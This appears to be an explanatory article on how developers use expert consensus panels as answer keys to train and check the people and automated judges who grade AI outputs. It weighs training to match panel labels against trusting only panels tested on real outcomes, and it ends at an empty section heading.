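# Expert consensus panels as substitute ground truth for training raters

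## How expert panels supply the answers for rater training

An expert consensus panel is a group of specialists who examine the same case and settle on one answer. People use these panels when they need a correct answer and no test or later event can supply one in time. Medical researchers use them to decide which study patients had a disease, and exam boards use them to set the right score for a sample essay. AI developers use them to train and check raters, the people who grade an AI system's outputs.

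Suppose a chatbot advises a 40-year-old woman to move half her pension into bonds. A rater has to grade that advice this week so the developer can use the grade to train its next model, but whether the advice was good will depend on markets and her life over the next twenty years. Raters who are learning to recognize good advice gain very little from practice items without answers, so several financial planners grade the items first, and their joint grade becomes the answer key.

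*ShiJianBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI investment advisors, comes close to this. Two people independently scored advisory episodes for logic and realism, and domain experts settled the differences. The developers call the resulting 300 episodes "ground truth", though this ground truth rests entirely on judgments. In some fields, nothing firmer ever becomes available. "There's no blood test for a good response," said one of the experts who rated AI answers on mental health for *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026).

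### Agreement and accuracy

The outcome of a case is what later happened or what someone independently established, such as a confirmed diagnosis or a resolved forecast. A panel label is the answer a group of experts assigns to a case whose outcome is unknown. Agreement is how often or how closely judges' answers match each other, while accuracy is how often or how closely a judge's answers match the outcomes.

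A rater's agreement with the panel can differ widely from the rater's accuracy. Suppose a panel labels 100 AI replies about chest pain as safe or unsafe, and a rater gives the same label on 90 of them, for 90% agreement. Hospital records later show that the panel was wrong on 15 of the 100, so its own accuracy was 85%. If the rater's ten disagreements were all on replies the panel got wrong, the rater's accuracy is 95%. If they were all on replies the panel got right, the rater's accuracy is 75%.

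Psychologists who study measurement distinguish reliability from validity. Judges are reliable when they give the same answer, and their answer is valid when it is right. Much of the practical literature blurs the two by calling agreement with the panel "accuracy". *Robust ROI Detection in Whole Slide Images Guided by Pathologists' Viewing Patterns*, for example, defines the diagnostic accuracy of community pathologists as their agreement with three eminent colleagues.

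*Symptom checkers*, a review of software that advises patients, describes a "delayed-type reference standard", in which the panel meets after some time has passed, looks at how each patient's symptoms developed, and decides which advice would have been appropriate. These labels rest partly on outcomes and partly on the panel's judgment, but someone has to follow up every patient, including those the software told to stay at home.

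### Four ways to make a panel label

The simplest procedure is a majority vote. Each expert judges the item alone, and a preset rule (more than half, for instance) turns the votes into a label. The experts can't influence one another, and the vote count is a rough record of how hard the item was. But some items produce no majority. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, eight pathologists with a median of 34 years' experience examined slides of 792 skin lesions. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, and between five and seven agreed on another 37.4%. The most experienced member of the panel chose the label for the remaining 72 lesions (9.1%).

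In discussion to consensus, the experts meet and talk until they agree on an answer. They may discuss every item from the start, or judge alone first and discuss only the items on which they differ. The three dermatopathologists in the slide study read 240 cases alone, then agreed on a diagnosis for each over six full-day meetings around a shared microscope. They also wrote guidelines for every case. A vote doesn't produce such guidelines, which a trainer will want when explaining to raters why an answer counts as correct.

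A senior reviewer usually acts as a tiebreaker. In *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, two gum-disease specialists classified each case from the full chart and X-rays, then discussed their disagreements. They resolved five and referred seven to a third, more experienced specialist, whose ruling was binding. For data-protection reasons, this specialist saw only standardised case summaries, without the X-rays, and therefore decided the hardest cases with less information than the first two had. The study acknowledges this weakness.

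The Delphi method replaces the meeting with written rounds, and it has four rules.

- **Anonymity.** Panel members do not know who gave which answer, so a famous name or a loud voice should carry less weight.
- **Repetition.** Everyone answers the same questions more than once and may revise.
- **Controlled feedback.** Between rounds a coordinator circulates a summary of the group's answers, often with reasons, and the members do not argue with each other directly.
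- **A stopping rule.** The organisers decide beforehand what ends the process, such as a given level of agreement or a maximum number of rounds.

In a hypothetical panel, ten clinicians rate an AI reply from 1 (inappropriate) to 9 (appropriate). In the first round, six give it 7 or more and four give it 3 or 4. The coordinator reports this split to the panel, along with an anonymous comment that the reply doesn't include a question about other medication. In the second round, four of the six high raters lower their scores, so eight of the ten now rate the reply at 4 or below. This meets an 80% agreement rule, and the item needs no further rating.

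Stopping rules vary. *Validating the Accuracy of a Patient-Facing Clinical Decision Support System* had ten experts check diagnoses from back-pain software and required eight of them to agree. The researchers revised whatever fell short and sent it back to the experts. *Therapeutic interventions for heart failure in Colombia* required only 70% agreement from its panel of cardiologists. Neither threshold was based on evidence about outcomes in these cases, and whether Delphi rounds make answers more accurate is a separate question. Researchers also use the term "Delphi" loosely. The dermatopathologists called their method a modified Delphi approach, although they sat together at one microscope and so were not anonymous to each other.

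Many projects use these procedures in sequence. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a process for labeling AI news answers in which experts rate alone and a senior expert decides where they differ. When the difference looks like a deep disagreement between reasonable people, a larger group decides instead, and votes if it cannot agree.

The order of the steps can bias the result. *Accuracy of DentalMonitoring's artificial intelligence* used the majority answer of three experts, who discussed the case as a group when all three differed. If the panel's answer then differed from the AI's, an outside expert saw both answers and made the final decision. This review could raise the AI's score but never lower it, because nobody rechecked the cases where the panel and the AI agreed and might have shared a mistake.

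### The training loop

Expert labels are used at several successive stages of rater training. The fullest account comes from educational testing, where companies have long had to make thousands of essay raters score alike. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), from ETS, the organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL, starts with exemplars, which are real responses whose scores several experts have agreed on. ETS wants a "true consensus" behind each score, because an exemplar with a doubtful score can teach raters to make errors. It also wants the exemplars to include odd and difficult responses, which makes consensus harder to reach because experts are most likely to disagree about difficult responses.

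Raters train by scoring practice responses, then seeing the panel's score for each one and hearing the reasons for it. According to the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education, the state's scorers first answer the test question themselves, then score a "training pack" and discuss it. Raters of classroom teaching in *I code or AI code* (2026) had two days of instruction, scored five sample lessons alone, received individual feedback, discussed the scores with the trainer, and repeated the exercise on five more lessons. Personnel psychologists use a more structured version called frame-of-reference training, which teaches raters a common standard through practice ratings and feedback on expert scores.

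Candidates then take a certification test. ETS states that the correct answers "should be consensus scores". Programmes commonly allow a second attempt, and those who fail again are sent home or back to training. Massachusetts gives candidates two chances per question and bars anyone who fails from scoring that question.

AI projects have copied the format. In *MENLO* (2025), which measured how native AI text sounds in 47 languages, the authors answered the practice tests beforehand and retrained raters who scored below 80%. *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, gave its student and PhD-level raters ten items and required at least eight correct answers. Of the 33 crowd workers recruited, 24 passed a separate test.

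On a test of only ten yes-or-no questions with a pass mark of eight, a person who guesses will pass about one time in eighteen, and a rater who would match the key on 80% of all possible items will fail about one time in three. ETS advises programmes to estimate how consistent their pass and fail decisions are. It also notes that people who fail never score live work, so a programme cannot easily learn whether those who pass are the better raters. It suggests a special study that lets people who fail score anyway.

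Raters who pass then score gold items, which have a preset answer and are hidden among their live work. ETS calls these validity responses. In one ETS case study, they made up about every twentieth response for an experienced and stable pool of raters. In another, they made up every tenth response for people who scored only once a year. At one in twenty, a rater who scores 200 essays in a day sees ten gold items, so the day's result is about as noisy as the ten-item test. ETS has programmes combine results over longer periods.

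Raters who fall below the threshold face retraining or removal, and the programme may discard and replace their scores. Supervisors also re-score samples of a rater's work ("backrating"), though ETS notes that this compares the rater with one supervisor's opinion rather than a consensus. Some organisers instead pay raters for matching the expected answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes an experiment in which 90 online workers were each given nine comparisons of AI answers, two of them gold, and received a bonus if they got both gold ones right.

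A panel sets the practice answers, the certification key and the gold items, so a rater can score very well at all three stages without anyone checking a single judgment against what later happened.

Developers then use the ratings to train reward models, which score another model's outputs during training. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), on training AI systems with human feedback, lists the decisions that designers face at this stage, including whether to validate ratings against their own gold labels and whether to drop raters who give too many unexpected answers. Automated judges, which are AI models that grade outputs, depend on experts just as directly, because developers usually check them against human labels before using them. If expert labels are inconsistent, *Thomson* (2026) points out, the validation of the judge is unreliable too, however good its design.

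Reported figures for such judges depend partly on how the developers obtained them. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), an automated judge matched the physicians' rating exactly on 178 of 200 treatment plans (89%), but the physicians had seen the judge's first, uncalibrated rating before they confirmed or corrected it. The *ShiJianBench* developers tuned their judge on the 300 labelled episodes and then measured its agreement on the same 300, which tends to overstate agreement. Goldfarb and colleagues used a held-out test set.

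### How to measure agreement

Raw percentages overstate how well raters agree, because two people who guess will still coincide some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when two raters sort items into categories:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each rater kept their proportion of yes and no answers but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

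In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of OpenAI's HealthBench test of medical answers, two physicians judged whether AI answers met written criteria. They agreed on 75.6% of 911 items. If each says yes to half the items, they will both say yes by chance on 25% (0.5 × 0.5) and both say no on another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here it is (0.756 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.512, which matches the reported figure.

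Correcting for chance lowers the agreement score more when one answer is much more common than the others. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases in the original HealthBench data, so their raw agreement was slightly higher than that of the Japanese pair. But 77% of their judgments were passes. Two raters who each pass 77% of items at random will agree on 64.6% of them, so the physicians' kappa is only about 0.36. This is a rough calculation, since some cases had more than two physicians. A percentage or a kappa is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the labels were distributed. For ordered scores, such as essay marks from 1 to 5, testing companies prefer a weighted kappa, which counts a miss by three points as worse than a miss by one.

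The intraclass correlation suits numerical scales. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from the raters or noise. Some versions are unaffected when a rater always scores two points too high, because the items keep the same ranking, but others fall, so a report should state which version it used. Clinical raters for *ADAPTS* (2026), which tested AI scoring of psychiatric interviews, had to reach 0.8 before they could collect data. Weekly checks followed to catch raters whose standards drifted.

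Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with any number of raters, with categorical or numerical ratings, and when some raters skipped some items. Goldfarb and colleagues set 0.67 as their minimum. Two experts reached 0.83 when they sorted news sources by type and 0.72 when they judged neutrality, but only 0.65 on the direction of political lean. They reached 0.69 on whether a source was state-controlled, but few such sources were in the test set, so the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.52 to 0.83. The true value could therefore be below 0.67.

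None of the three statistics uses outcomes as input, so raters who all make the same mistake on the same items will score a perfect 1. ETS acknowledges a milder version of this problem, warning that agreement between raters cannot confirm that they are using the scoring guide as intended.

### What panels look like in practice

The best survey of real panels comes from diagnostic research, where a panel often decides who had the disease so that researchers can evaluate a new test. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, reviewed 81 such studies, the latest from 2012. Of the 63 that reported panel size, 46% used two experts and 29% used three, and the largest panel had nine. The reviewers thought these numbers were low, because researchers convene panels when the diagnosis is not straightforward. The panel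 decided in a joint session in 51 studies, while 17 studies combined individual verdicts.

Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues (2025), in *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*, found 318 studies from the decade after the earlier review's cutoff. Nearly a third of them evaluated software, including AI. The median panel had three experts. The most common procedure, used in 33% of studies, was now to combine independent judgments by a rule. In another 27% the panel discussed every case, in 11% it discussed only the cases where experts disagreed, and 8% used a tiebreaker. Panels in AI evaluation seem no larger, since the median HealthBench case had two physicians.

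The second review found several problems that also matter when building an answer key. Only about 5% of studies recorded how certain the experts were, so readers usually cannot tell a unanimous label from one that barely passed. In 18% of studies, the panel saw the result of the test being evaluated, which can bias the label towards that result. Some researchers also excluded patients on whom the panel could not agree. Kellerhuis and colleagues strongly advise against this because removing the hard cases makes a test look better. A rater would probably also look better on a certification test that contains only items with a clear consensus.

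Studies often leave unclear what their panels did. Bertens and colleagues reviewed 81 studies and found key details missing from 83% of them. Many authors wrote "consensus diagnosis" without saying whether the panel had discussed anything. A decade later, about a fifth of studies still did not make clear how the panel reached its decisions. *The LEADING guideline* now sets reporting standards for expert panels in medicine and psychiatry. Better reporting would at least let others repeat a panel's procedure. Even fewer studies have checked whether the panel's answers were right. Of the 81 that Bertens and colleagues reviewed, ten compared the panel's diagnosis with any other method, and four compared it with what happened to the patients afterwards.

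## The case for training raters to match expert consensus

Few researchers have checked panel labels against outcomes, but a developer who needs 10,000 AI answers graded this month still has to train the raters on something. People who favour training on panel labels usually begin by pointing out that untrained raters disagree a great deal, and that much of the disagreement has little to do with the answers they are grading. Some raters mark everything harshly, some reward length, and some take "helpful" to mean friendly while others take it to mean correct.

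Ratings of employees give some idea of how large these differences can be. Scullen and colleagues (2000) analysed two large samples of workplace ratings and attributed an average of 58% of the variance to the habits of the individual rater. Mount and colleagues estimated 72%. Psychologists often treat this part of the variance as bias. Some of it may be real information, because an employee's boss and colleagues see different behaviour, but this explanation doesn't apply to raters of AI answers, who all read the same text.

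Such habits distort the data even when each rater is perfectly consistent. Suppose two answers are equally good, but a harsh rater gives answer A a 3 out of 5 and a lenient rater gives answer B a 4. The developer's data ranks B higher, and a model trained on that data will learn to imitate B. Two raters with a common standard would have given both answers the same score.

A panel can supply that standard quickly. The outcome of this week's pension advice won't be known for twenty years, but three financial planners can label a set of practice items in an afternoon. Even when an outcome is known, raters learn little from it alone. If a forecaster correctly gives an event an 80% chance, it will still fail to happen one time in five. A rater who saw only that failure would learn to mark down good reasoning. Panel members can examine the reasoning and tell the rater what was good about it.

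### Why three experts can beat one

Suppose three experts label each reply safe or unsafe. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, so one expert's mistake on a reply makes the others no more likely to get it wrong. All three will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of replies, and exactly two will be right on 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 38.4%. If the panel uses the majority's label, it will therefore be right on 89.6% of replies.

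| Number of experts | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time | If 60% | If 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40.0% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 35.2% | 64.8% | 89.6% |
| 5 | 31.7% | 68.3% | 94.2% |
| 9 | 26.7% | 73.3% | 98.0% |

Under Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), adding independent experts makes a panel's majority vote more accurate only if each expert is right more than half the time. If each is right less often than that, adding experts makes the vote less accurate. Averaging scores on a scale has a similar benefit. If the experts' errors are independent, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of experts. If four experts' scores are each off by about 0.6 points, their average will typically be off by about 0.3.

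Training can pass some of this gain on to the rater without anyone consulting outcomes. A rater who starts out right on 70% of replies might learn to match the panel on 90% of them, at the same rate whether the panel is right or wrong. The rater would then be right when matching a correct panel label (0.896 × 0.9 = 80.6%) or departing from a wrong one (0.104 × 0.1 = 1.0%). The total is 81.7%, slightly better than a single expert.

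The calculation is valid only if the experts' errors are independent, and experts who trained together may well make similar errors. If all three make the same mistakes on the same replies, the majority is right only 80% of the time and the trained rater 74%.

### Frame-of-reference training, step by step

The evidence that people can learn a panel's standard comes mostly from personnel psychology. Psychologists first tried training raters to avoid known errors, such as leniency and the halo effect, in which one impressive quality raises the scores for all the others. Raczynski (2014), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy*, recounts how this approach lost favour. A rater who has learned to distrust uniformly high marks will misjudge an excellent teacher. In 1980 Bernardin and Pence split 72 students into three groups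 and had them rate two instructors on 13 aspects of teaching. The students trained to avoid leniency and halo showed less of both, but their ratings were further from those of an independent comparison group than untrained students' ratings were.

Bernardin and Pence's third group received an early version of frame-of-reference training. Pulakos tested a fuller version in 1984 with 108 undergraduates, who rated videos of managers talking to employees. Those who received only frame-of-reference training came closest to the experts' scores, and those who received only error training were furthest away.

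Gorman, Jackson and colleagues describe a typical training session in *Beyond rating accuracy*. It prepared trainees to rate executives who played a sales manager in a meeting with a subordinate. The session took about 45 minutes and had five steps.

1. The trainer reads out the definition of each quality on the form (analysis, decisiveness, leadership, confrontation and interpersonal sensitivity) and what the points on its scale mean.
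2. The trainer describes behaviour that would earn different ratings on each scale.
3. The trainees watch a practice video of someone who does well on some qualities and badly on others, and they rate it.
4. Their ratings go up on a whiteboard, and the group discusses them.
5. The trainer gives the target score for each quality and explains why the person in the video deserves it.

Woehr (1994), in *Understanding Frame-of-Reference Training*, proposed that training gives raters a shared picture of good and bad performance, which they use to take in and remember what they see. In the paper's experiment, trained raters gave more accurate ratings.

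The steps don't all contribute equally. *Rater training*, an experiment on the separate components, compared them with a more demanding control group than earlier studies had used. Repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on the practice improved it further. Training content designed to improve accuracy made raters agree more with each other but no more accurate than the control group. If that holds for AI grading, a developer who sends raters a long guideline and no feedback will get raters who agree more with each other but are perhaps no more accurate. Step 5 would also be especially important, because any mistake in the target score would carry over into the most effective part of the training.

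### How well it works

Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, pooled the results of 29 studies covering four kinds of training. Frame-of-reference training improved rating accuracy the most. The other three kinds teach raters to avoid errors, to record behaviour carefully, or to understand the qualities listed on the rating form. Raczynski calls the effect of frame-of-reference training large, while Vergis, Leung and Roberston (2020), in *Rater Training in Medical Education*, describe all four kinds as moderately effective. By convention, a medium effect is 0.5 standard deviations and a large one is 0.8. With a medium effect, the average trained rater is more accurate than about 69% of untrained raters, and with a large one, about 79%.

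Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, repeated the analysis with more than four times as many studies and again found that the training works. The gain depended on how researchers measured accuracy, and was greatest on two measures. One was Borman's differential accuracy, which correlates a rater's scores with the experts' scores and so ignores whether the rater is too generous overall. If the experts give four people 2, 3, 4 and 5, a rater who gives them 3, 4, 5 and 6 has a perfect correlation despite scoring everyone a point too high. That error may not matter when AI raters only choose the better of two answers, but it matters a lot when they decide whether an answer is safe enough to pass.

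Training also compares well with other ways to improve ratings. Wirz, Melchers and colleagues compared the effects of assessors' training, professional background and team size, using ratings from a simulated selection procedure with 383 participants. Training had the strongest effect on accuracy.

The evidence from medicine is much weaker. Vergis and colleagues found 14 controlled or before-and-after studies of training for physicians who assess trainees. Four tested ratings of technical skills such as suturing, and none showed a benefit. Four of the ten on other skills did. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training, and two of the four technical studies used these same surgeons. In another technical study, the eight surgeons had little room to improve, because those without training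 already had a reliability of 0.80. Many of the 14 studies were small, and their overall quality was poor to moderate. The only one Vergis and colleagues rate highly gave physicians a four-day workshop, and their agreement was still better eight months later. The medical results don't refute the psychologists' findings, but they make it unsafe to assume that a short video will turn busy professionals into consistent raters.

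### What "accuracy" means in these studies

In nearly all this research, a rating counts as accurate if it is close to the score that experts assigned. Psychologists call the experts' scores "true scores", a term that somewhat overstates what they are. The experts who scored Gorman and colleagues' videos were three graduate students in psychology with an average of three years' experience as assessors. They rated each video alone and then met to agree on final scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, they settled on 2.7 for the weaker executive's analysis and 4.0 for the stronger one's.

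The training studies therefore show that people who learn the reasons for experts' scores on one video will score the next video more like experts. The training achieves what a developer who trusts the panel wants, but the results are not evidence that the experts were right.

Some true scores are supported by more than expert consensus. In *Individual Differences Correlates of Accuracy in Evaluating Others’ Performance Effectiveness*, Borman wrote 16 scripts in which people performed two jobs at levels of effectiveness chosen in advance. Experts then rated actors' performances of the scripts. When the experts' scores match the level a script was meant to show, two separate judgments support the label. Researchers could do the same for AI raters by planting known errors in answers, although this only works for faults people know how to create.

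Sulsky and Balzer set out the main objections to true scores in 1988, and Gorman and colleagues list three of them. Researchers define true scores in different ways, so "accurate" may not mean the same thing from one study to the next. The experts often disagree among themselves. The procedure that produces the scores may also not fit the idea of a true score, because three people negotiate a number that is supposed to exist independently of them. Gorman and colleagues add that most accuracy measures subtract the expert's score from the rater's, so the result contains the noise in both.

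Chirico and colleagues discussed the need for true scores in a 2004 note, and Gorman and colleagues tried to judge training without them. They pooled four earlier experiments with 471 students, 302 of whom had received frame-of-reference training, and examined what accounted for differences in their ratings. The training had its clearest effect on ratings of the weaker of two performances, and the university where students took it made little difference. This method avoids scoring each student against a key, but an assessment panel had already decided which performance was weaker.

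Raczynski offers a better defence. The experts in that study had helped design the writing test, its scoring guide and its training, so they knew how the designers meant essays to be scored. On this argument, a 4 for organisation means whatever those experts would call a 4, and there is no further fact for them to get wrong. The argument also applies when an AI developer wants answers in a particular house style. It does not apply to a diagnosis or a forecast, which is right or wrong regardless of what the scoring guide's designers intended. Much of AI grading mixes the two kinds of judgement, since raters may have to decide both whether an answer is clear, which depends largely on the chosen standard, and whether a dose is safe, which does not.

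### Essay and speech raters

Essay scoring is closer to AI grading than job appraisal is, because in both, raters read a text and apply a written guide. Raczynski randomly assigned 66 experienced raters to two versions of frame-of-reference training, and 62 finished. Both groups studied the same essays, with the experts' scores and short explanations. Raters in one group worked alone and met individually with a trainer twice. Raters in the other discussed the essays together with a trainer. Both groups then scored the same 50 essays from 1 to 5 on ideas, organisation, style and conventions.

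The raters gave exactly the experts' score about 71% of the time for ideas, 76% for organisation, and 73% for both style and conventions. Fewer than 1% of scores were more than a point away. The two methods worked about equally well, although most people who worked alone finished in six hours and the discussion groups took nine. That suggests the raters learned mostly from the labelled examples and the explanations. The experiment had no untrained group, so it can't show how much they learned from them.

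These figures probably overstate the raters' accuracy a little. Four experts had scored about 175 essays independently, and Raczynski used only those on which at least three agreed. For ideas, raters who had worked alone matched the key on about 79% of essays when all four experts had agreed, but on about 63% when one expert had differed by a point. Scores for conventions were the only ones that showed no clear drop. The raters may have made more mistakes on the difficult essays, or the key may have been less reliable there, so that some of the apparent mistakes were defensible scores. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

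Other researchers have tested the same raters before and after training. Raczynski reports that Weigle did this in 1998 with 16 essay raters, who became more consistent with themselves, though some were still harsher than others. Davis, in *Rater Expertise in a Second Language Speaking Assessment*, followed 20 experienced English teachers as they scored recordings from the TOEFL speaking test. In the first session, they had only some previously scored examples as a guide. They then studied the scoring guide, reviewed examples with explanations, and practised scoring, seeing the reference score after each attempt. After this training, they scored 100 recordings in each of three more sessions over about three weeks.

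After the training, the teachers agreed more with each other and with the reference scores. Further experience added little except somewhat more agreement with the reference scores. But their severity and internal consistency had already been good enough for a real test in the first session, before they had seen the scoring guide. Scored examples alone seem to have taught these teachers much of the standard. The better raters went back to the examples more often and took longer over their decisions. The study had no comparison group, so practice may account for some of the improvement, but it is worth keeping the panel's examples in front of raters while they work, since this is easy to do.

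All these checks need expert scores, which are expensive. Wind (2012), in *Evaluating the Quality of Ratings in Writing Assessment*, looked for a way to find poor raters without them. Twenty raters and a committee of six to eight experts scored the same 365 student essays. On average, a rater gave the same score as another rater about 58% of the time. Wind reports a correlation of 0.94 between this rate of agreement and an index of "accuracy agreement", which counts how often two raters both matched the committee or both missed it. Two raters who give an essay the same score always count towards the index, even if both missed, so the two measures would tend to rise together whatever the committee had decided. The correlation therefore doesn't show that raters who agree with each other also agree with experts.

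Wind's result on erratic raters is more useful. A statistical model predicted each score from the student's ability, the rater's severity and the difficulty of the quality being rated. Raters whose scores strayed further from the predictions were less accurate when measured against the committee's scores, with a correlation of −0.74. If this holds up, a programme could identify raters who need help from the pattern of their own scores. But the result rests on only 20 raters, and in the thesis Rater 19 is the most accurate on one index and the least accurate on another, so one of the indices may run in the opposite direction from the one described.

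### Expert standards for AI news answers

Goldfarb and colleagues describe the most complete recent attempt to train raters of AI answers to match expert consensus. They work at Forum AI, which builds AI evaluation systems, so they have a stake in the result. They built an automated judge, but first they had to get experts to apply a common standard to AI answers about the news.

Forum AI first chose its experts by having candidates work through cases that already had scores and others that were ambiguous. It judged them on how carefully they reasoned rather than on whether their answers matched, which is how candidates for rating jobs are usually judged. Senior experts in several fields then gave several hundred hours of interviews. The interviewers showed them real AI answers and asked what they noticed, what they compared it with, and what would have changed their minds.

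A small internal group turned the transcripts into written standards and revised them until outside experts could apply them consistently. The standard for neutrality is a flowchart that first sorts questions by type. If a user asks for the case for one side, a one-sided answer counts as neutral and a refusal is a failure. If the question contains a false premise, the answer has to correct it without overcorrecting. If the question is about what the government should do, the answer should be balanced. Each rule has examples of answers that pass and fail, much like the anchors in frame-of-reference training.

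Other experts, most of whom had not worked on the standards, then labelled a gold set. They included tenured scholars and journalists who had covered one subject for decades. Their labels went through the sequence already described, from separate ratings to a senior expert's ruling and, as a last resort, a vote. When the same disagreement kept coming up, the team took it as a sign that a definition was unclear and rewrote the instructions.

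The experts' agreement on the held-out test items fell below the team's own minimum only for political lean. For whether a source was state-controlled, Krippendorff's alpha fell from 0.93 on the calibration items to 0.69 on the test items.

Goldfarb and colleagues then tested how well the automated judge reproduced the experts' final labels. They used F1, which combines the share of the judge's positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. A perfect score is 1. The judge scored 0.81 on the type of source, 0.97 on state control, 0.86 on neutrality and 0.79 on political lean.

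The judge of source quality, which had expert guidance, detected bad sources with a kappa of 0.79 against the experts' labels. Two AI coding agents that had to invent their own standards from a short description of the task reached 0.30 and 0.03. The gap was smaller for whole answers, where the guided judge's scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.37, compared with 0.16 and 0.14 for the agents.

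The comparison supports a modest version of the case for panels, which is that a capable model doesn't arrive at these experts' standard unaided and has to be taught it. The comparison can't show that the standard is good, because the experts who set it also supplied the answers. It also can't separate the effect of the written standards from the effects of the labelled examples and the extra rounds of refinement, because the agents lacked all three. Goldfarb and colleagues plan experiments to separate them.

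Goldfarb and colleagues justify their trust in experts partly by citing Kahneman and Klein, who argued in 2009 that expert intuition is reliable where the world is regular and experts get feedback on their judgments. Parts of medicine arguably meet these conditions. Judgments of neutrality in news are harder to fit, since editors don't learn from later events whether an article was neutral. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus is not objective truth, and that they don't yet know whether another equally qualified panel would have set a materially different standard.

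## The case for trusting only panels tested against outcomes

Some researchers accept that raters need a common standard but think a panel should set it only if the panel has been accurate on cases where the answer later became known. They don't think agreement among experts is enough, because experts can all make the same mistake.

A panel with a good record could label replies whose outcomes nobody knows yet, provided they resemble the ones on which it did well. But developers use panels mostly because outcomes are missing, so the panels they need most are the hardest to test. Anyone who would trust only tested panels therefore needs a way either to predict which experts will be right or to generalize from a short record to questions that nobody can check.

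### Where experience makes people accurate

The Forum AI team defended expert panels by relying on *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, by the psychologists Kahneman and Klein, but the paper also gives reasons to be careful with panels. Kahneman and Klein set out to explain why their opinions of experts differed so much, and found that they agreed about most things. Klein had studied fire commanders who usually thought of only one plan, and it worked. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and he still felt sure he could tell how each would do after the training school's statistics showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing.

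They concluded that people develop reliable intuitions only under two conditions. The environment has to be regular, meaning that the signs an expert can observe have a stable relationship to what happens next. The expert also needs long practice with quick, clear feedback. A regular environment can still involve a lot of luck, as in poker, where good bets win more often even though any one of them may lose.

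Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions fairly well. Some could recognise a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, and when researchers questioned them closely, they identified signs that weren't yet in the medical literature. Long-range political forecasters meet neither condition, and Philip Tetlock found in 2005 that highly educated experts forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers.

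Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often correctly predicted which patients on the ward would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue with unwashed hands, which spread the disease. Colleagues who had seen his predictions come true would probably have chosen him for any expert panel.

Even a real expert is usually an expert in only part of the job. An analyst may be good at judging whether a company will sell more next year but have no skill in judging whether its shares are cheap. Similarly, a financial planner may reliably notice when an AI's pension advice breaks a tax rule but have no idea whether bonds will beat shares over twenty years. A panel would need a track record on both kinds of judgment, and a good record on tax rules might make its members too confident about bonds. Their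 confidence wouldn't help a developer decide which judgments to trust, because people feel sure when their information fits together, even if it is poor.

Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that researchers paid too little attention to the tasks experts perform. Those who studied decisions had looked mostly at experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who studied thinking had looked at experts in fields such as physics, so the two groups reached different conclusions. Shanteau found that livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts performed well. Experienced stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, admissions officers and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Nurses, auditors and physicians appeared on both lists because they were good at some parts of their work and bad at others. Researchers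 have sometimes tested physicians' diagnoses against confirmed causes of death.

According to Shanteau, experts do better when they judge things that don't change, when the work is repetitive and predictable, when they can break a problem into parts, and when they get feedback. They do worse when they judge human behaviour. By these standards, a panel that grades AI-written code should be fairly trustworthy, since programmers find out within seconds whether code runs. A panel that grades replies to people in a mental health crisis has most of the disadvantages. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that decision-making expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

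These conditions don't settle which panels are right. Kahneman and Klein wrote about quick intuitions, while panel members can look things up, calculate and argue. A mathematician can check a proof correctly without ever having had feedback on a similar one. If a panel's field fails the two conditions, its members' years of experience are a poor reason to trust them, but they may be able to give other reasons.

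### What agreement can show without outcomes

Other researchers have tried to recognise experts from their answers alone. In 1974 the psychologist Hillel Einhorn proposed agreement with each other as a necessary condition for people to count as experts. This is sound for questions with a right answer, because if two physicians disagree about whether a reply is safe, one of them is wrong. The physicians who graded answers for HealthBench disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Two physicians who disagree that often make at least 22.5 errors between them per 100 replies, so their average accuracy can't exceed 88.75%.

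Agreement does not rule out very low accuracy. The same two physicians could have made the same mistake on all the other 77.5 replies, which would make their average accuracy 11.25%. Nobody expects real physicians to do that badly, but that expectation comes from what we know about medicine, not from the agreement figure.

Einhorn's condition can also exclude the best person available. Suppose one expert is right on 95% of replies, and the rest of the panel share a mistaken rule and are right on 70%. The expert must then disagree with them on at least 25% of replies and will look like the weakest member.

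In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined panels whose members' estimates could be compared with the true values. How closely the experts agreed did not predict how well their panel performed. A few estimates were also wrong by enormous amounts, which makes it doubtful that the average settles near the truth as a panel grows. The calculation in which four experts halve the typical error assumes that such extreme mistakes are rare.

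### An index built from consistency

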